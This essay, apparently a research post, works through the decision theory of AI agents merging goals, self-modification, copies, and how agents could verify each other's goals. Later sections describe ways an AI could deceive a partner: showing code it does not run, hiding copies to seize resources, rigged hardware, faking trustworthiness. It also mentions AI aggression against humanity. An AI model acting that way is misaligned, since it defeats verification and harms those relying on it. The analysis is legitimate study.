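For example, let M be 100, d be 40 and l be 5. If half of what the merged agent controls counts for A, then t must exceed 35/45, or about 0.78. If the share is 0.45, the merger is worth 45 to A and t must exceed 35/40, or 0.875. If the share is 0.4, the merger is worth 40 to A, which is what A already expects without it, so no level of trust is enough. The table adds a case in which B can do less damage by cheating.

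| Share that counts for A | Trust needed if l is 5 | Trust needed if l is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 0.45 | 0.875 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | No level is enough | No level is enough |

Limiting the damage to A if it changes its goal alone reduces how much A needs to trust B, but it cannot make up for giving A too small a share. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, A gets 3 if both players change their goals, 1 if neither does and 0 if only A does. A should therefore rewrite its goal if the chance that B will too is greater than one in three.

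B's share has to pass the same test. Suppose B has the same payoffs as A and each unit counts for only one of them. With perfect trust, both gain from any split that gives A between 40 and 60 units. If each is 90% sure of the other, each needs about 43.9 units, so A's share must lie between 43.9 and 56.1. If both are less than 78% sure, no split satisfies both, although the merger would add 20 units to the 80 they expect separately. They would find it easier to agree if some resources counted for both, as a common defence against a third party might.

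The disagreement payoff may be hard to estimate because it includes what A could get by force. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that an AI's likelihood of attacking humanity depends mainly on how much it expects from cooperation compared with successful and failed aggression. A can make the same comparison with B. Suppose a war would destroy 20 of the 100 units and leave the winner with the other 80. If A has a 45% chance of winning, it expects 36 from fighting, which is less than the 40 it expects from living alongside B, so d stays at 40. If its chance is 60%, it expects 48 from fighting, so d rises to 48 and A would have to be about 96% sure of B to accept an even share.

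In that case B would accept less, since it would expect only 32 units from the war. If the two trusted each other perfectly, any merger that gave A between 48 and 68 units would suit them both. But if A were certain to win without any losses, it would already expect all 100 units, and B would have nothing to offer it.

All these payoffs are in units of A's utility, which may not be proportional to its resources. Suppose that A's utility is the square root of the resources it gets, so each extra unit adds less utility than the one before. Merging at an even share is then worth 7.07 to A, disagreement 6.32 and being cheated 2.24. A would need to be 85% sure of B instead of 78%, because the possible loss is now larger relative to the possible gain.

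The formula takes t as given, but how A could find out whether B has really changed is a large, separate subject. The formula also treats s as known, although A can only predict what the merged agent will do, including whether it will change its goal again.

### What share would a shared goal give?

A fully impersonal goal doesn't guarantee A any share. Suppose the merged agent maximises total welfare and has 100 units to hand out. A turns each unit into 1 unit of welfare, and B, whose hardware is slightly more efficient, turns it into 1.01. Giving everything to B produces 101 units of welfare, and every other division produces less. So B gets everything, s is zero, and A would refuse if it foresaw this.

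The result is less extreme if each extra unit does less good than the last. If welfare rises with the square root of resources and B still gets 1% more welfare from the same resources, the merged agent gives A 49.5 units and B 50.5. But total welfare also includes strangers' welfare. If eight others benefit from resources about as much as A and B do, each of the ten gets roughly 10 units, far less than the 40 that A expects without a merger.

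An equally weighted sum of A's resources and B's leaves out the strangers, but it doesn't guarantee A or B a share. Every way of dividing 100 units between them gives the same score of 50, so the merged agent has no preference among the divisions. If one party were even slightly easier to supply, that party would get everything. Changing A's weight to 0.51 would give A everything, so B would refuse to merge.

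The founders could avoid this by building diminishing returns into the new goal. For instance, the merged agent could maximise

s × log r(A) + (1 − s) × log r(B),

where r(A) and r(B) are again the two parties' resources. If it can give each unit to either of them, it does best by this goal when A gets exactly the share s.

However, a guaranteed share can leave both parties worse off. Suppose that one of them will be easier to supply, but neither knows which. The merged agent can use its materials to provide 120 units for the easier party or 100 for the other. If it always divides the materials evenly, A gets 60 units or 50, an average of 55. If it gives everything to the easier party, A has an even chance of 120 units or nothing, an average of 60. If both parties simply want as many units as possible on average, both would choose the gamble. A selfish agent might therefore accept a goal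 that could leave it with nothing, as long as it does not yet know whether it will lose.

### Two mergers that fail

Dai described a case in which neither side benefits from an even split. One AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe ends up as its item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or convert half the universe each. Two selfish agents would be in the same position if each needed 60 of the 100 available units of hardware to keep running.

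If they merge in the way Dai proposed earlier, their successor maximises a weighted sum of the two utilities. Suppose the weights are equal and the successor would have a 90% chance of reaching the target for staples and an 88% chance for paperclips. It will always pursue staples. The paperclip AI can work this out beforehand, so it refuses to merge. The successor would not toss a coin to be fair, because that would score 0.89 on the sum of the utilities, while choosing staples scores 0.9. In standard decision theory, a gamble never has a higher expected utility than the best of its possible outcomes.

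Dai concluded that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational AI yet agree to merge into an "irrational" one, and that the notion of rationality might need to be broader. In this case, a simpler remedy is to toss the coin before the merger. The AIs first agree to build a successor that has only the winner's goal. Before the toss, the paperclip AI expects half of 0.88, or 0.44, and the staple AI expects 0.45. If each expects only 0.3 without a deal, both should accept, and the successor is an ordinary maximiser.

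The coin doesn't have to be fair. With disagreement payoffs of 0.3, both sides gain from any coin that gives paperclips a chance of winning between about 34% and 67%, so the stronger party can bargain for better odds. Once the coin has landed, the loser has nothing left to gain from the deal, so the two AIs would have to hand over their resources, or bind themselves in some other way, before they toss it.

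Different beliefs can also prevent a merger. In Dai's other example, two AIs find an alien safe with a combination lock. Trying a combination costs $1, which either AI could otherwise spend on something worth 2 units of utility to it. The contents are worth 3 to each. Both AIs are 90% confident that they have guessed the combination, but their guesses differ because they held different beliefs before seeing any evidence (different priors).

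If they stay separate, each tries its own guess and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If they merge and average their priors, the new AI gives each guess a probability of only 0.45. Trying one is worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, which is less than the 2 it could get by spending the dollar elsewhere. The new AI therefore leaves the safe shut. Each original AI thinks this is a mistake, so it refuses to merge.

A coin toss over goals would not help, because the two AIs already value the contents equally. They could try the lock first and merge afterwards, but that works only for a disagreement they know about and can settle quickly. A merged agent will act on its own beliefs for as long as it exists, so when A estimates the merger's value, it must consider the decisions those beliefs will lead to as well as the weights in the new goal.

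### Can self-interest favour giving up selfish motives?

Parfit (1984) discussed a similar problem for people in *Reasons and Persons*. He examined the self-interest theory, on which each person's one supremely rational aim is for their own life to go as well as possible. He argued that most people would be worse off if they were "never self-denying", meaning that they never did what they believed would be worse for them.

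In one of Parfit's examples, a man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver and offers her a large reward, payable at his home, if she takes him there. Once he is home, paying would be worse for him, and he knows that he never does what is worse for him. He blushes or changes his tone whenever he lies, so the driver can tell that he will not pay, and she leaves him there for the night. If he had been disposed to keep his promises even when doing so was worse for him, he would have got home.

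Parfit argued that the man cannot simply decide to pay, even though that decision would get him the lift, because nobody can decide to do what they know they will not do. The man would first have to become someone who keeps such promises. Miller and colleagues make a similar point when they explain why an AI cannot always keep its goal and just change its behaviour.

Parfit also described a more violent case, based on the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*. A robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children one by one if he refuses. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. If the man hands over the gold, the robber may still kill the whole family so that they cannot identify his car. The man has a drug that briefly makes people very irrational. After he takes it, he begs the robber to shoot the children because he loves them. Threats and torture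 can no longer make him open the safe, so the robber's best option is to leave. Taking the drug was rational, even though the man acts very irrationally under its influence.

Parfit denied that a theory of rationality condemns itself if it implies that people should become less rational. Under the self-interest theory, people have a single aim, that their lives go as well as possible, and being rational matters only as a means to that aim or as a part of it. If they would do better with other motives, the theory implies that they should acquire them. Some of their later actions will then be bad for them, but the larger benefit outweighs this harm. A can reason in the same way about a merged agent that sometimes gives everything to B. Such decisions are no reason to refuse the merger if A still expects to gain overall.

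The philosopher David Gauthier argued for a stronger conclusion, that if being trustworthy is in one's interests, it is rational to keep a promise even when doing so turns out to be worse for oneself. He also argued that the drugged man's crazy behaviour was in his interests, because it convinced the robber. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replied by changing the case so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. The man then has no need to act crazily. If he still burns his manuscripts, he only harms himself, and it is hard to believe that this is rational.

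Parfit gave another example in which two people share a desert island and one has a bomb. She threatens to set it off unless the other works for her, and he can avoid slavery only by becoming someone who visibly ignores threats. Then, in a careless moment, she threatens to blow them both up unless he gives her a coconut. Gauthier at first accepted that it would be rational for him to refuse and die. He later allowed that people need not keep a disposition once they know it has made their lives worse. Parfit then supposed that ignoring threats had once saved the man's life, so he was still better off for having become disposed to ignore them, and that rescuers had just landed on the beach. Even Gauthier's revised view implies that it would be rational for the man to refuse to give up the coconut and die.

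A does not need to settle this dispute. Gauthier and Parfit agree that it can be rational to acquire a disposition that will sometimes work against one's own interests. They disagree about whether it is rational to act on the disposition afterwards, but A only has to decide whether to acquire it.

A more serious difficulty is that appearing trustworthy may serve an agent better than being trustworthy. Someone who seems honest gets the benefit of every agreement and can break those that nobody will check. Parfit accepted this, but set it aside by assuming that nobody can deceive anyone else. Gauthier relied on the weaker claim that people are "translucent", meaning they can't always hide their intentions. If A could fool B at no risk, the present-goal test would favour a fake rewrite over a real one. A's reason to change therefore depends on B's ability to detect a fake.

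### Goals that only their holder can fulfil

The stranded man benefits from becoming trustworthy because getting home is good for him whatever he comes to want later. Some selfish goals for machines work the same way. If A wants a certain machine to have plenty of resources, or wants someone to keep it powered and in good repair, the merged agent can provide these things even after A has stopped wanting them. Providing them still counts toward A's present goal, so s can be large.

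Other goals can be achieved only if the agent keeps them. A might want to be an agent that controls resources and uses them for its own benefit. Whatever the merged agent spends on A's old hardware doesn't count toward this goal, so s is zero and A refuses to merge on any terms, as long as it expects to get something of value without merging.

A goal can mention its holder without depending on the holder continuing to have it. Parfit pointed out that some desires are conditional on their own persistence. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want this only if they still feel like swimming then. Other desires are not conditional in this way. After meeting a stranger on a train, a person may strongly hope that she achieves her ambitions, while knowing that the hope will soon fade. In another of his examples, a man spends fifty years wanting Venice to be saved and wanting to be one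 of its saviours. The wish to be a saviour is about himself, but he would say he wants it fulfilled even if he later stops caring.

If the wish to swim has gone by moonrise, the swimmer loses nothing by staying on the beach. An agent whose goals were all conditional in this way would not object to a rewrite, but it would have no motive for one either, since nothing it received afterwards would matter to it. Unlike the swimmer, an agent that refuses to merge minds losing its goal, because having the goal is part of what it wants.

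An agent at the opposite extreme wants to fulfil as many of its own desires as possible, whatever they turn out to be. Parfit discussed a version of the self-interest theory on which a person should give equal weight to all their present and future desires. An agent with this aim could count the merged agent's successes as its own and would easily give up its present desires, but like the hedonistic chess agent, it would hardly need a partner.

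An agent's goal may also combine upkeep with control. Suppose that each unit spent on A's upkeep is worth 0.7 to A, plus another 0.3 if A controls the unit for its own ends. Without a merger, A controls 40 units and scores 40. If the merged agent spends 50 units on A's upkeep, A scores only 35 because it no longer controls them, so it refuses a deal that it would accept if it cared only about upkeep. Even if A trusts B completely, it needs more than 57 of the 100 units. If B cares only about upkeep and expects 40 units without a merger, it can still agree to that. If B has the same mixed goal as A, each needs more than 57 units, and there aren't enough for both.

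## Do agents with copies have a further reason to give up selfish goals?

So far, A and B have been strangers with separate histories. But if B is a copy of A, the two were a single agent until someone made the copy. Before then, that agent could have decided, without bargaining with anyone, how A and B would treat each other.

In the discussion under *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai gave an example in which an agent would want to give up its selfish goals. Someone is about to copy an agent that cares only about its own pleasure. One of the two copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy.

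Suppose an egoist is about to be copied, and one copy, the chooser, will either keep 1 unit of pleasure or give the other copy 2 units. The egoist thinks it is equally likely to turn out to be either copy. It therefore expects 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 units if the chooser keeps and 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit if the chooser gives, so it wants the chooser to give. But the chooser will know which copy it is, and if it is still an egoist, it will keep the 1 unit because giving would leave it with nothing. The original egoist can prevent this by adopting, before it is copied, a goal that counts both copies' pleasure equally. This raises its own expected pleasure by 0.5 units, so it has a selfish reason to make the change.

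The argument for goal preservation supports this rewrite. Before the copying, the egoist cares about whichever copy it will become, so it gives some weight to both. If it leaves its code alone, each copy will care only about itself, because "my pleasure" will refer to that copy's pleasure. The egoist therefore has to change the text of its goal to keep ranking outcomes as it does now.

The egoist also avoids most of the trouble strangers have trusting each other. It changes its goal once, before it is copied, and both copies inherit the new goal. Each copy can remember the change and infer that the other has the same goal, as long as nobody has tampered with either since.

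Dai's example assumes that the egoist might become either copy. Egoists could define their own future in other ways, and some of those egoists would have no reason to change their goals.

| What the egoist counts as its future | Value if the chooser keeps 1 | Value if the chooser gives 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Either copy, with equal chances | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both copies at once | 1 | 2 |
| Only the copy that chooses | 1 | 0 |
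| Only the other copy | 0 | 2 |

Suppose the egoist identifies with its old hardware and regards the new copy as someone else. If the original will be the chooser, the egoist wants to stay selfish. If the copy will be the chooser, the egoist still has no reason to become generous itself. It wants the copy to be generous, and would do best to give it the goal of serving the original.

### The counterfactual mugging

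In the post, Dai argued that two of the three designs for a selfish agent described earlier are not reflectively consistent, because they refuse to pay in a case called the counterfactual mugging. These are the first design, whose utility depends on its perceptions, and the third, which stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observations.

The case comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest being that can predict the agent's decisions, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent learns of this only after the coin has landed tails, and it will never meet Omega again.

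Before the toss, being an agent that pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while being one that refuses is worth nothing. After tails, paying just loses $100. An agent that knew about the game in advance could commit itself to paying. Nesov suggested a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it refused. The agent could also rewrite its goal so that it would want to pay.

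The agent that sees heads and the one that sees tails are related much like Dai's two copies, since one can give up a little so that the other gets a lot, but only one of these two agents will ever exist.

An agent of the first design refuses to pay because it discards possibilities that its observations have ruled out. One participant in the discussion illustrated this with a simplified AIXI that considers only two worlds, one for each result of the toss. Once it learns that the coin landed tails, it gives the tails world a probability of 1, so keeping the $100 scores higher than paying. Another participant suggested that AIXI would pay if its goal counted the money of all its copies across many universes. But Omega could replace the coin with the quadrillionth digit of pi, and ask for money if the digit is odd. The digit is the same in every universe, so if it is odd, no copy gets the $10,000.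 Agreeing to pay would still have been a good bet for an agent that did not know the digit.

An agent of the third design refuses because, on seeing tails, it stops caring about the version of itself that would have seen heads. Both agents would have wanted to change themselves beforehand. An agent of the second design has no such motive, because observations can't change its written description of whom to benefit. In Dai's first example, each copy will work for both copies if the description fits both, or for one particular machine if it fits only that one.

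This is a form of dynamic inconsistency, in which an agent's desires at different times conflict. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on LessWrong, gives a more familiar example. Someone might be indifferent between $100 in one week and $200 in two weeks, but strongly prefer $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. Updateless decision theory is meant to remove such conflicts. *Another attempt to explain UDT* says "You're all your copies at once" until you learn which one you are.

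DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, disputes that an agent makes a mistake when it refuses to pay. On this view, an agent at two different times is treated as two decision-makers. The later one knows more and should do what is best from its own point of view. If the two together do badly, neither was fully in control of the result. Forming an intention also doesn't bind one's later self, just as endorsing a social norm doesn't oblige other people to follow it.

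But DiGiovanni agrees that an earlier self should bind the later one if it can. In the copying example it can, because the original knows what is coming and can edit its code. In Nesov's story, the agent learns of the offer too late, and only a general rewrite made earlier would have helped.

### Changing before the first observation

If an agent should change before it learns which copy it is, perhaps it should change as early as possible. A commenter on Skalse's post, cousin_it, claimed that a very smart agent would modify itself at startup, before it observed anything. It would adopt a weighted sum of all its copies' selfish utilities, weighting each by the agent's prior probability of being that copy.

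These weights can be set without bargaining and don't have to be equal. In Dai's example, if the egoist thinks it has a 70% chance of being the chooser, keeping the 1 unit is worth 0.7 to it and giving 2 is worth only 0.6, so under the new goal the chooser would keep the unit. The egoist wants the chooser to give only if it thinks its chance of being the chooser is below two in three.

The sum becomes harder to define when the number of copies can vary. Suppose a coin toss decides whether there will be one copy or two. Before learning the result, each copy can pay x for a ticket that returns 1 unit if there are two. If the goal is to maximize the copies' total gain, the expected value of buying is 0.5 × 2(1 − x) − 0.5 × x, so they should buy at any price below two thirds. If the goal is to maximize their average gain, they should buy only below one half.

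An egoist that expects to be exactly one of the copies wants them to follow the average. The same evidence therefore leads agents with different goals to make different purchases. This fits Armstrong's general claim in *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) that when agents are unsure where or who they are, what they should do depends on whether they are selfish or altruistic towards each other.

Skalse thought that cousin_it's argument proved too much, because it would imply that very intelligent agents hardly ever have different utility functions. Any agents with different preferences have a reason to cooperate if conflict would leave them worse off than enforcing cooperation. Some might adopt a shared utility function without communicating, just by predicting what the others would do, which is called acausal trade.

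The commenter answered that copies are a much easier case. Agents with identical code reason identically before they observe anything, so there is hardly any trade to arrange. Nobody had yet formalized such trade between agents with different code. This seems a fair reply to Skalse, because an agent that might, at startup, become either of two copies has a selfish interest in both, whereas A may never have had any chance of becoming B.

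Chris van Merwijk raised more practical objections. The agent might not know that it has copies. It might need an external device to reprogram itself, which it could not use without first observing something. Its design might also make the change very difficult. Two human sociopaths, for example, could not adopt the average of their goals without significantly changing how their brains work. He thought it unwise to assume that future AIs would find this easier. cousin_it agreed that the claim was mostly about idealised agents that follow updateless decision theory.

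The argument can still hold for a system that becomes intelligent by learning from data, even though the system will have observed a great deal before it could understand the argument. If someone copies the system after it has learned, both copies share that whole history, so the system can't use it to work out which copy it will be. The argument depends on whether the agent can act before it gets information that favours one copy over another. Copies that wake up in identical rooms might still be able to make the change themselves, before they look at the labels on the doors.

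If the agent notices only later that it has copies, it may have missed its chance to gain by becoming generous. Once it knows it is the chooser, it gets 1 unit by staying selfish and nothing by becoming generous, so it should stay selfish according to the goal it has at that point.

### Freezing or rewinding

An agent that has become selfish in this way could still modify itself to stop its values from changing further, and Dai distinguished two ways to do this. The agent could freeze its current values, or it could decide that letting observations change them was a mistake and rewind them to an earlier state. If it rewound them to before its first observation, it would no longer be selfish, at least under the third design, in which agents start out caring about everyone.

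Suppose copy 1 and copy 2 have already separated, and someone is about to copy each of them again. One of copy 1's two successors will then face two decisions:

- It can keep 1 unit or give 2 to its new twin.
- It can keep another unit or give 2 to one of copy 2's successors.

Copy 1 is equally likely to become either of its own successors. If it doesn't change its code, the chooser will keep both units, so copy 1 expects half of 2, or 1. If it freezes its values, the chooser will care equally about itself and its twin but not about copy 2's successors. It will give the twin 2 units and keep 1, so copy 1 expects half of 3, or 1.5. If copy 1 rewinds its values, the chooser will give units away in both cases. The twin will get 2 units and a successor of copy 2 will get the other 2, so copy 1 again expects 1.

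Now suppose one of copy 2's successors faces the same two decisions. If copy 2 rewinds, one of copy 1's successors will receive 2 more units, which raises copy 1's expected payoff by 1 unit.

| Copy 1's choice | If copy 2 freezes | If copy 2 rewinds |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Rewind | 1 | 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever copy 2 does, copy 1 does better by freezing, and vice versa, yet both would do better if both rewound than if both froze. The agent they were before they separated would have wanted both to rewind, but neither copy still has that agent's goal. The present-goal test therefore favours freezing, unless copy 1's choice affects copy 2's choice or gives copy 1 evidence about it.

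Dai expected such an AI to freeze its values but was less sure about people. People judge themselves by something Dai called "normativity" or "philosophy", and they might conclude on reflection that their values should never have narrowed. They might also keep their present way of deciding because they don't want an alien one. Dai did not know which of these was right. An AI could rewind on such grounds only if it could judge its current goal by some standard other than that goal.

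One commenter proposed treating selfishness as a value that the agent knows only incompletely. The agent would assign a probability to each agent it might turn out to be, and keep learning which of them it should care about. An agent with this goal would not want to freeze its current best guess. But as the commenter noticed, the proposal seems to amount to Dai's second design, because whom the agent should benefit is a fixed fact that its observations merely reveal.

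### Generosity as evidence

Copy 1 and copy 2 run nearly the same code and face the same problem, so copy 1's choice may be evidence about copy 2's. Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its action would cause. On this view copy 1 should freeze, because it cannot influence copy 2. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should also consider what its action would be evidence of.

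Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* explains the idea with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each get a letter and must reply without talking to each other. A player who answers C gives $2 to each of the other 19 players, and a player who answers D gets $5. Each player cares only about their own bank balance. Each gets $38 if everyone answers C and $5 if everyone answers D, but whatever the others answer, a player gets $5 more by answering D.

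If the players are exact copies in identical surroundings, a player who answers C can expect the others to answer C too. Oesterheld argues that players who are merely similar should also cooperate if their decisions are correlated strongly enough. In this game, a fairly weak correlation is enough. A player who answers C gives up $5, and the others' answers are worth up to $38 to them, so C is better if choosing it raises the expected share of others who choose C by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

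Copy 1 needs a stronger correlation. Freezing is worth 0.5 more to copy 1 than rewinding, and copy 2's decision to rewind is worth 1 to copy 1. So copy 1 should rewind only if doing so makes it at least 50 percentage points more confident that copy 2 will too. Two copies that separated a moment ago might well be correlated enough, but a year of different experiences could weaken the correlation too much.

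As Bostrom noted, an evidential agent could either adopt an altruistic goal or just act as if it had one, but the two policies can lead to different choices once it learns what similar agents have done. If copy 1 sees that copy 2's successor has already given its 2 units, copy 1's own decision is no longer evidence of anything that matters to it. An agent that was only acting as if it cared may then keep its unit, while one that had rewritten its goal would give anyway. An evidential agent that foresees this has a reason to rewrite its goal before it learns what similar agents have done, if it thinks they will do the same.

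This kind of reasoning may matter little for partners that can observe one another. Oesterheld argues that it has few implications for dealings between agents on Earth, because they usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. The paper is mainly about agents in distant parts of a very large universe who will never meet. An agent that wants to reduce suffering could promote the values of distant agents who share its decision procedure but not its values, and they could reduce suffering where they are in return.

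Cooperation between distant agents requires each to care about what happens in the other's region. An AI that wants resources for its own hardware gains nothing from the goodwill of agents in another galaxy, because they can't send it anything. It might still gain if its goal counts distant copies as itself.

### Near-copies and strangers

The copying argument also applies to copies that differ from each other. If A expects that it might become either of two successors, one with a faster processor and different skills, it has an interest in both and can set their goals in advance. It can also prepare for copies that someone might make later. For example, if its owners keep a backup and might restore it in a year, A needs to change its goals before they make the backup. Once the two versions exist, the one that has been running all year has no selfish reason to care about the restored one,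 apart from any gains from cooperating with it.

Strangers have no such earlier moment. If A was never unsure whether it would turn out to be B, a weighted sum based on A's own prior gives B no weight. Evidential reasoning could also apply to B if the two think alike and each can benefit the other, but it weakens as their designs diverge and as they learn more about each other.

Even if A completely rewrote its goal to count all its copies equally, that goal would still benefit only A's own successors. If a thousand copies of A count one another equally and a thousand copies of B do the same, each group can act as one party without internal conflict. But the two groups still want the same resources for different beneficiaries. To merge, they would have to agree on terms and trust each other, just as two single agents would.

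## How could each side know that the other has really changed?

Copies that settle their goals before they separate can trust each other because each remembers the change. A and B have no such shared past, and each would gain by being the only one to stay selfish.

The prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, shows why. An agent that keeps its selfish goal always defects, and one that has come to maximise the sum of both payoffs always cooperates. So an agent's goal settles its move, and the decision that matters is which goal to have. Scored by the agents' original goals, the results are:

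| | B keeps its goal | B rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its goal | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets 5, B gets 0 |
| A rewrites | A gets 0, B gets 5 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

This is the prisoner's dilemma again, with "keep" in place of "defect". Each agent does better by keeping its goal whatever the other does, so both keep their goals and each get a payoff of 1.

B needs to know whether A has really changed before it changes its own goal, because finding out afterwards that A had stayed selfish would not help. By then B would want the largest sum, and cooperating with a defector produces a sum of 5, while defecting as well produces only 2. B would therefore keep cooperating, which would be the right choice given its new goal.

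### Changing only if the other side does

Both agents can now also choose a conditional rewrite, which takes effect only if the other agent verifiably makes the matching change. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B keeps | B rewrites | B rewrites conditionally |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| A rewrites | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A rewrites conditionally | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

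For A, the conditional rewrite is at least as good as the unconditional one whatever B does, and better if B keeps its goal. Neither agent has any reason to rewrite unconditionally, so both can rule it out. The conditional rewrite is then also at least as good as keeping the old goal. A gets 1 either way if B keeps its goal, but 3 instead of 1 if B also rewrites conditionally.

But the agents could still get stuck. There are two equilibria, or pairs of choices where neither agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. Both agents can rewrite conditionally, or both can keep their goals, since A gains nothing from an offer to change that B never takes up. If making an offer slightly lowers A's payoff, perhaps because A must open itself to inspection, A would be worse off for making an offer that B ignores. If the reduction is 0.1, A should make the offer only if it thinks there is more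 than a 5% chance that B will do the same.

A might also hope that B is naive enough to rewrite its goal unconditionally. Suppose B does so with probability q and makes a conditional offer with probability p. Compared with keeping its goal, A gains 2 points by making a conditional offer if B makes one too, and loses 2 if B rewrites unconditionally, so A should make the offer when p is larger than q. Two capable agents that have worked through the table should expect q to be close to zero.

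Miller and colleagues use a similar device in a model of AIs that meet in pairs. Each AI can reliably agree to cooperate only by signalling, through its utility function, that it will cooperate if the other sends the same signal.

The table leaves out who goes first. If each agent will rewrite its goal only after the other has, both could wait forever. A could avoid this by installing a clause that keeps its old goal in force until B installs a matching one. If B never does, A has lost nothing by going first.

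The agents must still switch on the shared goal together. If B's confirmation reaches A but A's confirmation never reaches B, A may change alone. This is the two generals problem in computer science, in which two armies must attack at the same time but their messengers may be captured, and no fixed number of messages can make both generals certain. The agents can reduce this risk but not remove it. In one protocol, their programs take turns sending encrypted ones and zeros, chosen partly at random, and neither may send more than one "one" beyond the number it has received. Each program treats the other as a partner if it receives enough ones before a deadline. Someone who wanted only one side to change would have to cut the connection at exactly the right moment without being able to read the messages. Requiring more ones makes a lucky guess less likely.

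### Building the successor together

A and B could avoid much of this problem by building a new machine together instead of each changing itself. As Dai noted, a new AI should be easier to check than an existing one. An existing AI can display one program and run another, but if two parties assemble a machine together, both can see what goes into it.

Tim Freeman, who took part in the early discussions of merging, proposed that an AI could use supervised construction to prove what code it runs. Both parties would watch a new machine being built to run the code the AI claims to have. The old AI would then give the new machine all its resources and shut down. Dai pointed out that the same technology would allow a merger if the other AI also handed over its resources and shut down. The parties would bargain over the code beforehand, so this method only enforces their agreement.

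The transfer is risky because A could hand its 40 units to C, the joint successor, only for B to keep its own 40. Dai's answer was to give C a fallback. If only A transfers its resources, C acts as A would have, and if only B does, C acts as B would have. C carries out the cooperative plan only if it has received resources from both. A can therefore go first without risk, since B gains nothing by holding back. The fallback works like a conditional rewrite, but neither party has to edit its own goal.

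The fallback works well for a paperclip AI, which doesn't mind who makes the paperclips. A selfish AI has to be more careful, because if C acts as A would have acted, C might gather resources for itself rather than for A. The code should instead require C to return A's units or spend them on A, and A should not shut down until B has paid.

The parties could also transfer their resources gradually, in ten instalments of 4 units each, so that neither has ever delivered over 4 units more than the other. They can program C to favour whichever side has delivered more, so that stopping early helps the other side. However, some assets can't be divided, such as a licence that A might hold or a service it might owe to a third party.

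The main weakness of joint construction is that A can inspect C thoroughly and still know little about what B has kept out of it. B might have copies of itself elsewhere, or allies who will act for it after it shuts down. A small hidden reserve may do little harm if A still gets the agreed share of what C controls, but a large one could let B's copy seize C's resources by force after A is gone. To rule this out, A would have to check everywhere B could have put a copy, which is much harder than checking one machine.

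The parties also depend on their tools. A chip may do something that its designers' plans don't show, and a better engineer might slip a flaw past a worse one. One remedy is for B to build ten supposedly identical machines and let A pick nine at random to take apart, leaving the tenth for use. If B has rigged one machine, there is a one in ten chance that it is the one left. If B has rigged them all, A is sure to open a rigged one. But A still has to recognise the flaw, and the method works only if the parties can spare nine machines. It is also little use to parties light years apart, who can't watch the same workshop.

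### Asking someone else to check

Agents that modify themselves could instead use the trusted third party that Dai suggested. Miller and colleagues describe a version in which a community of AIs agrees to let a program read each member's code and reveal only its utility function. A could then learn that B has the agreed goal without learning B's plans or the weak points in its software.

A single inspection is little evidence of what goals the agents will have a year later, so the parties might prefer a permanent monitor. They could both read its code, to make sure it favours neither, but not its working memory, which would hold what it had learned about each of them. The monitor would regularly report either that both still have the agreed goal or that it no longer has enough computing power to tell. If A and B keep improving themselves, they will have to keep improving the monitor too,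 and they may disagree about how.

As Dai pointed out, the last two groups would have no outsider to vouch for them, but the problem could arise earlier. Suppose three groups have equal resources. If two merge, the third will face a rival twice its size, so it has a reason to refuse to vouch for them, charge heavily for doing so, or give a false verdict. A third party is most useful when it knows a lot about both sides and has power over them, which also makes it dangerous to both if it is dishonest.

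The last two groups could build a referee together, just as they would build a joint successor. But they would need the same technology for joint construction, and they would have the same worries about hidden copies and faulty parts. If they trust that technology enough to build a referee, they might as well use it to build the successor.

### Showing the code

The easiest method seems to be for each agent to show the other its code, but B could hand over a program that it doesn't run. A might test the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment on A's own hardware, and compare its behaviour with B's. A match is evidence that the program is genuine, but only for the situations A tried. If B's real program differs only in how it behaves after the merger, the comparison may never reveal the difference.

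Some tests check the hardware instead. Suppose A knows exactly how B's processor works and sends B a program that takes 10 seconds to run directly on that processor. The program sends back an encrypted reply, and the fastest known machine that can imitate the processor would take 20 seconds to produce that reply. If the reply arrives after 10.5 seconds, A has good reason to think the program ran directly on the real processor. A would be wrong if B had secretly built a faster imitator, and the test covers only the processor that ran the program.

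Even when the code is genuine, A has to understand it. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, implies that no general procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it will behave in some specified way. A may still be able to understand particular programs, especially simple ones that B has written to be easy to check. B also has reasons not to show all its code, since A could use it to find security flaws or work out the worst terms B would accept.

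An agent's actions reveal something about its goals whether or not it shows its code. Miller and colleagues argue that an AI under observation by others of similar intelligence would constantly reveal what it cares about, because it would have to act against its own interests to mislead them. Misleading them would be even harder for an AI spread over light years, since it would have to coordinate the pretence between distant parts. Miller and colleagues also suggest that an AI which expects to meet its equals might even treat weaker beings well to make a good impression.

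B's past conduct is weakest as evidence when A needs it most, because a B that plans to cheat only once, after A has given up its resources, will behave well until then. If A leaves ten small temptations in B's way, a reformed B will ignore all ten, but so will a B that is waiting for something bigger, and the test doesn't help A tell them apart. Past conduct is also weaker evidence about an agent that can change its goals. Miller and colleagues reply that others could partly predict such changes, since the agent makes them to influence how others treat it.

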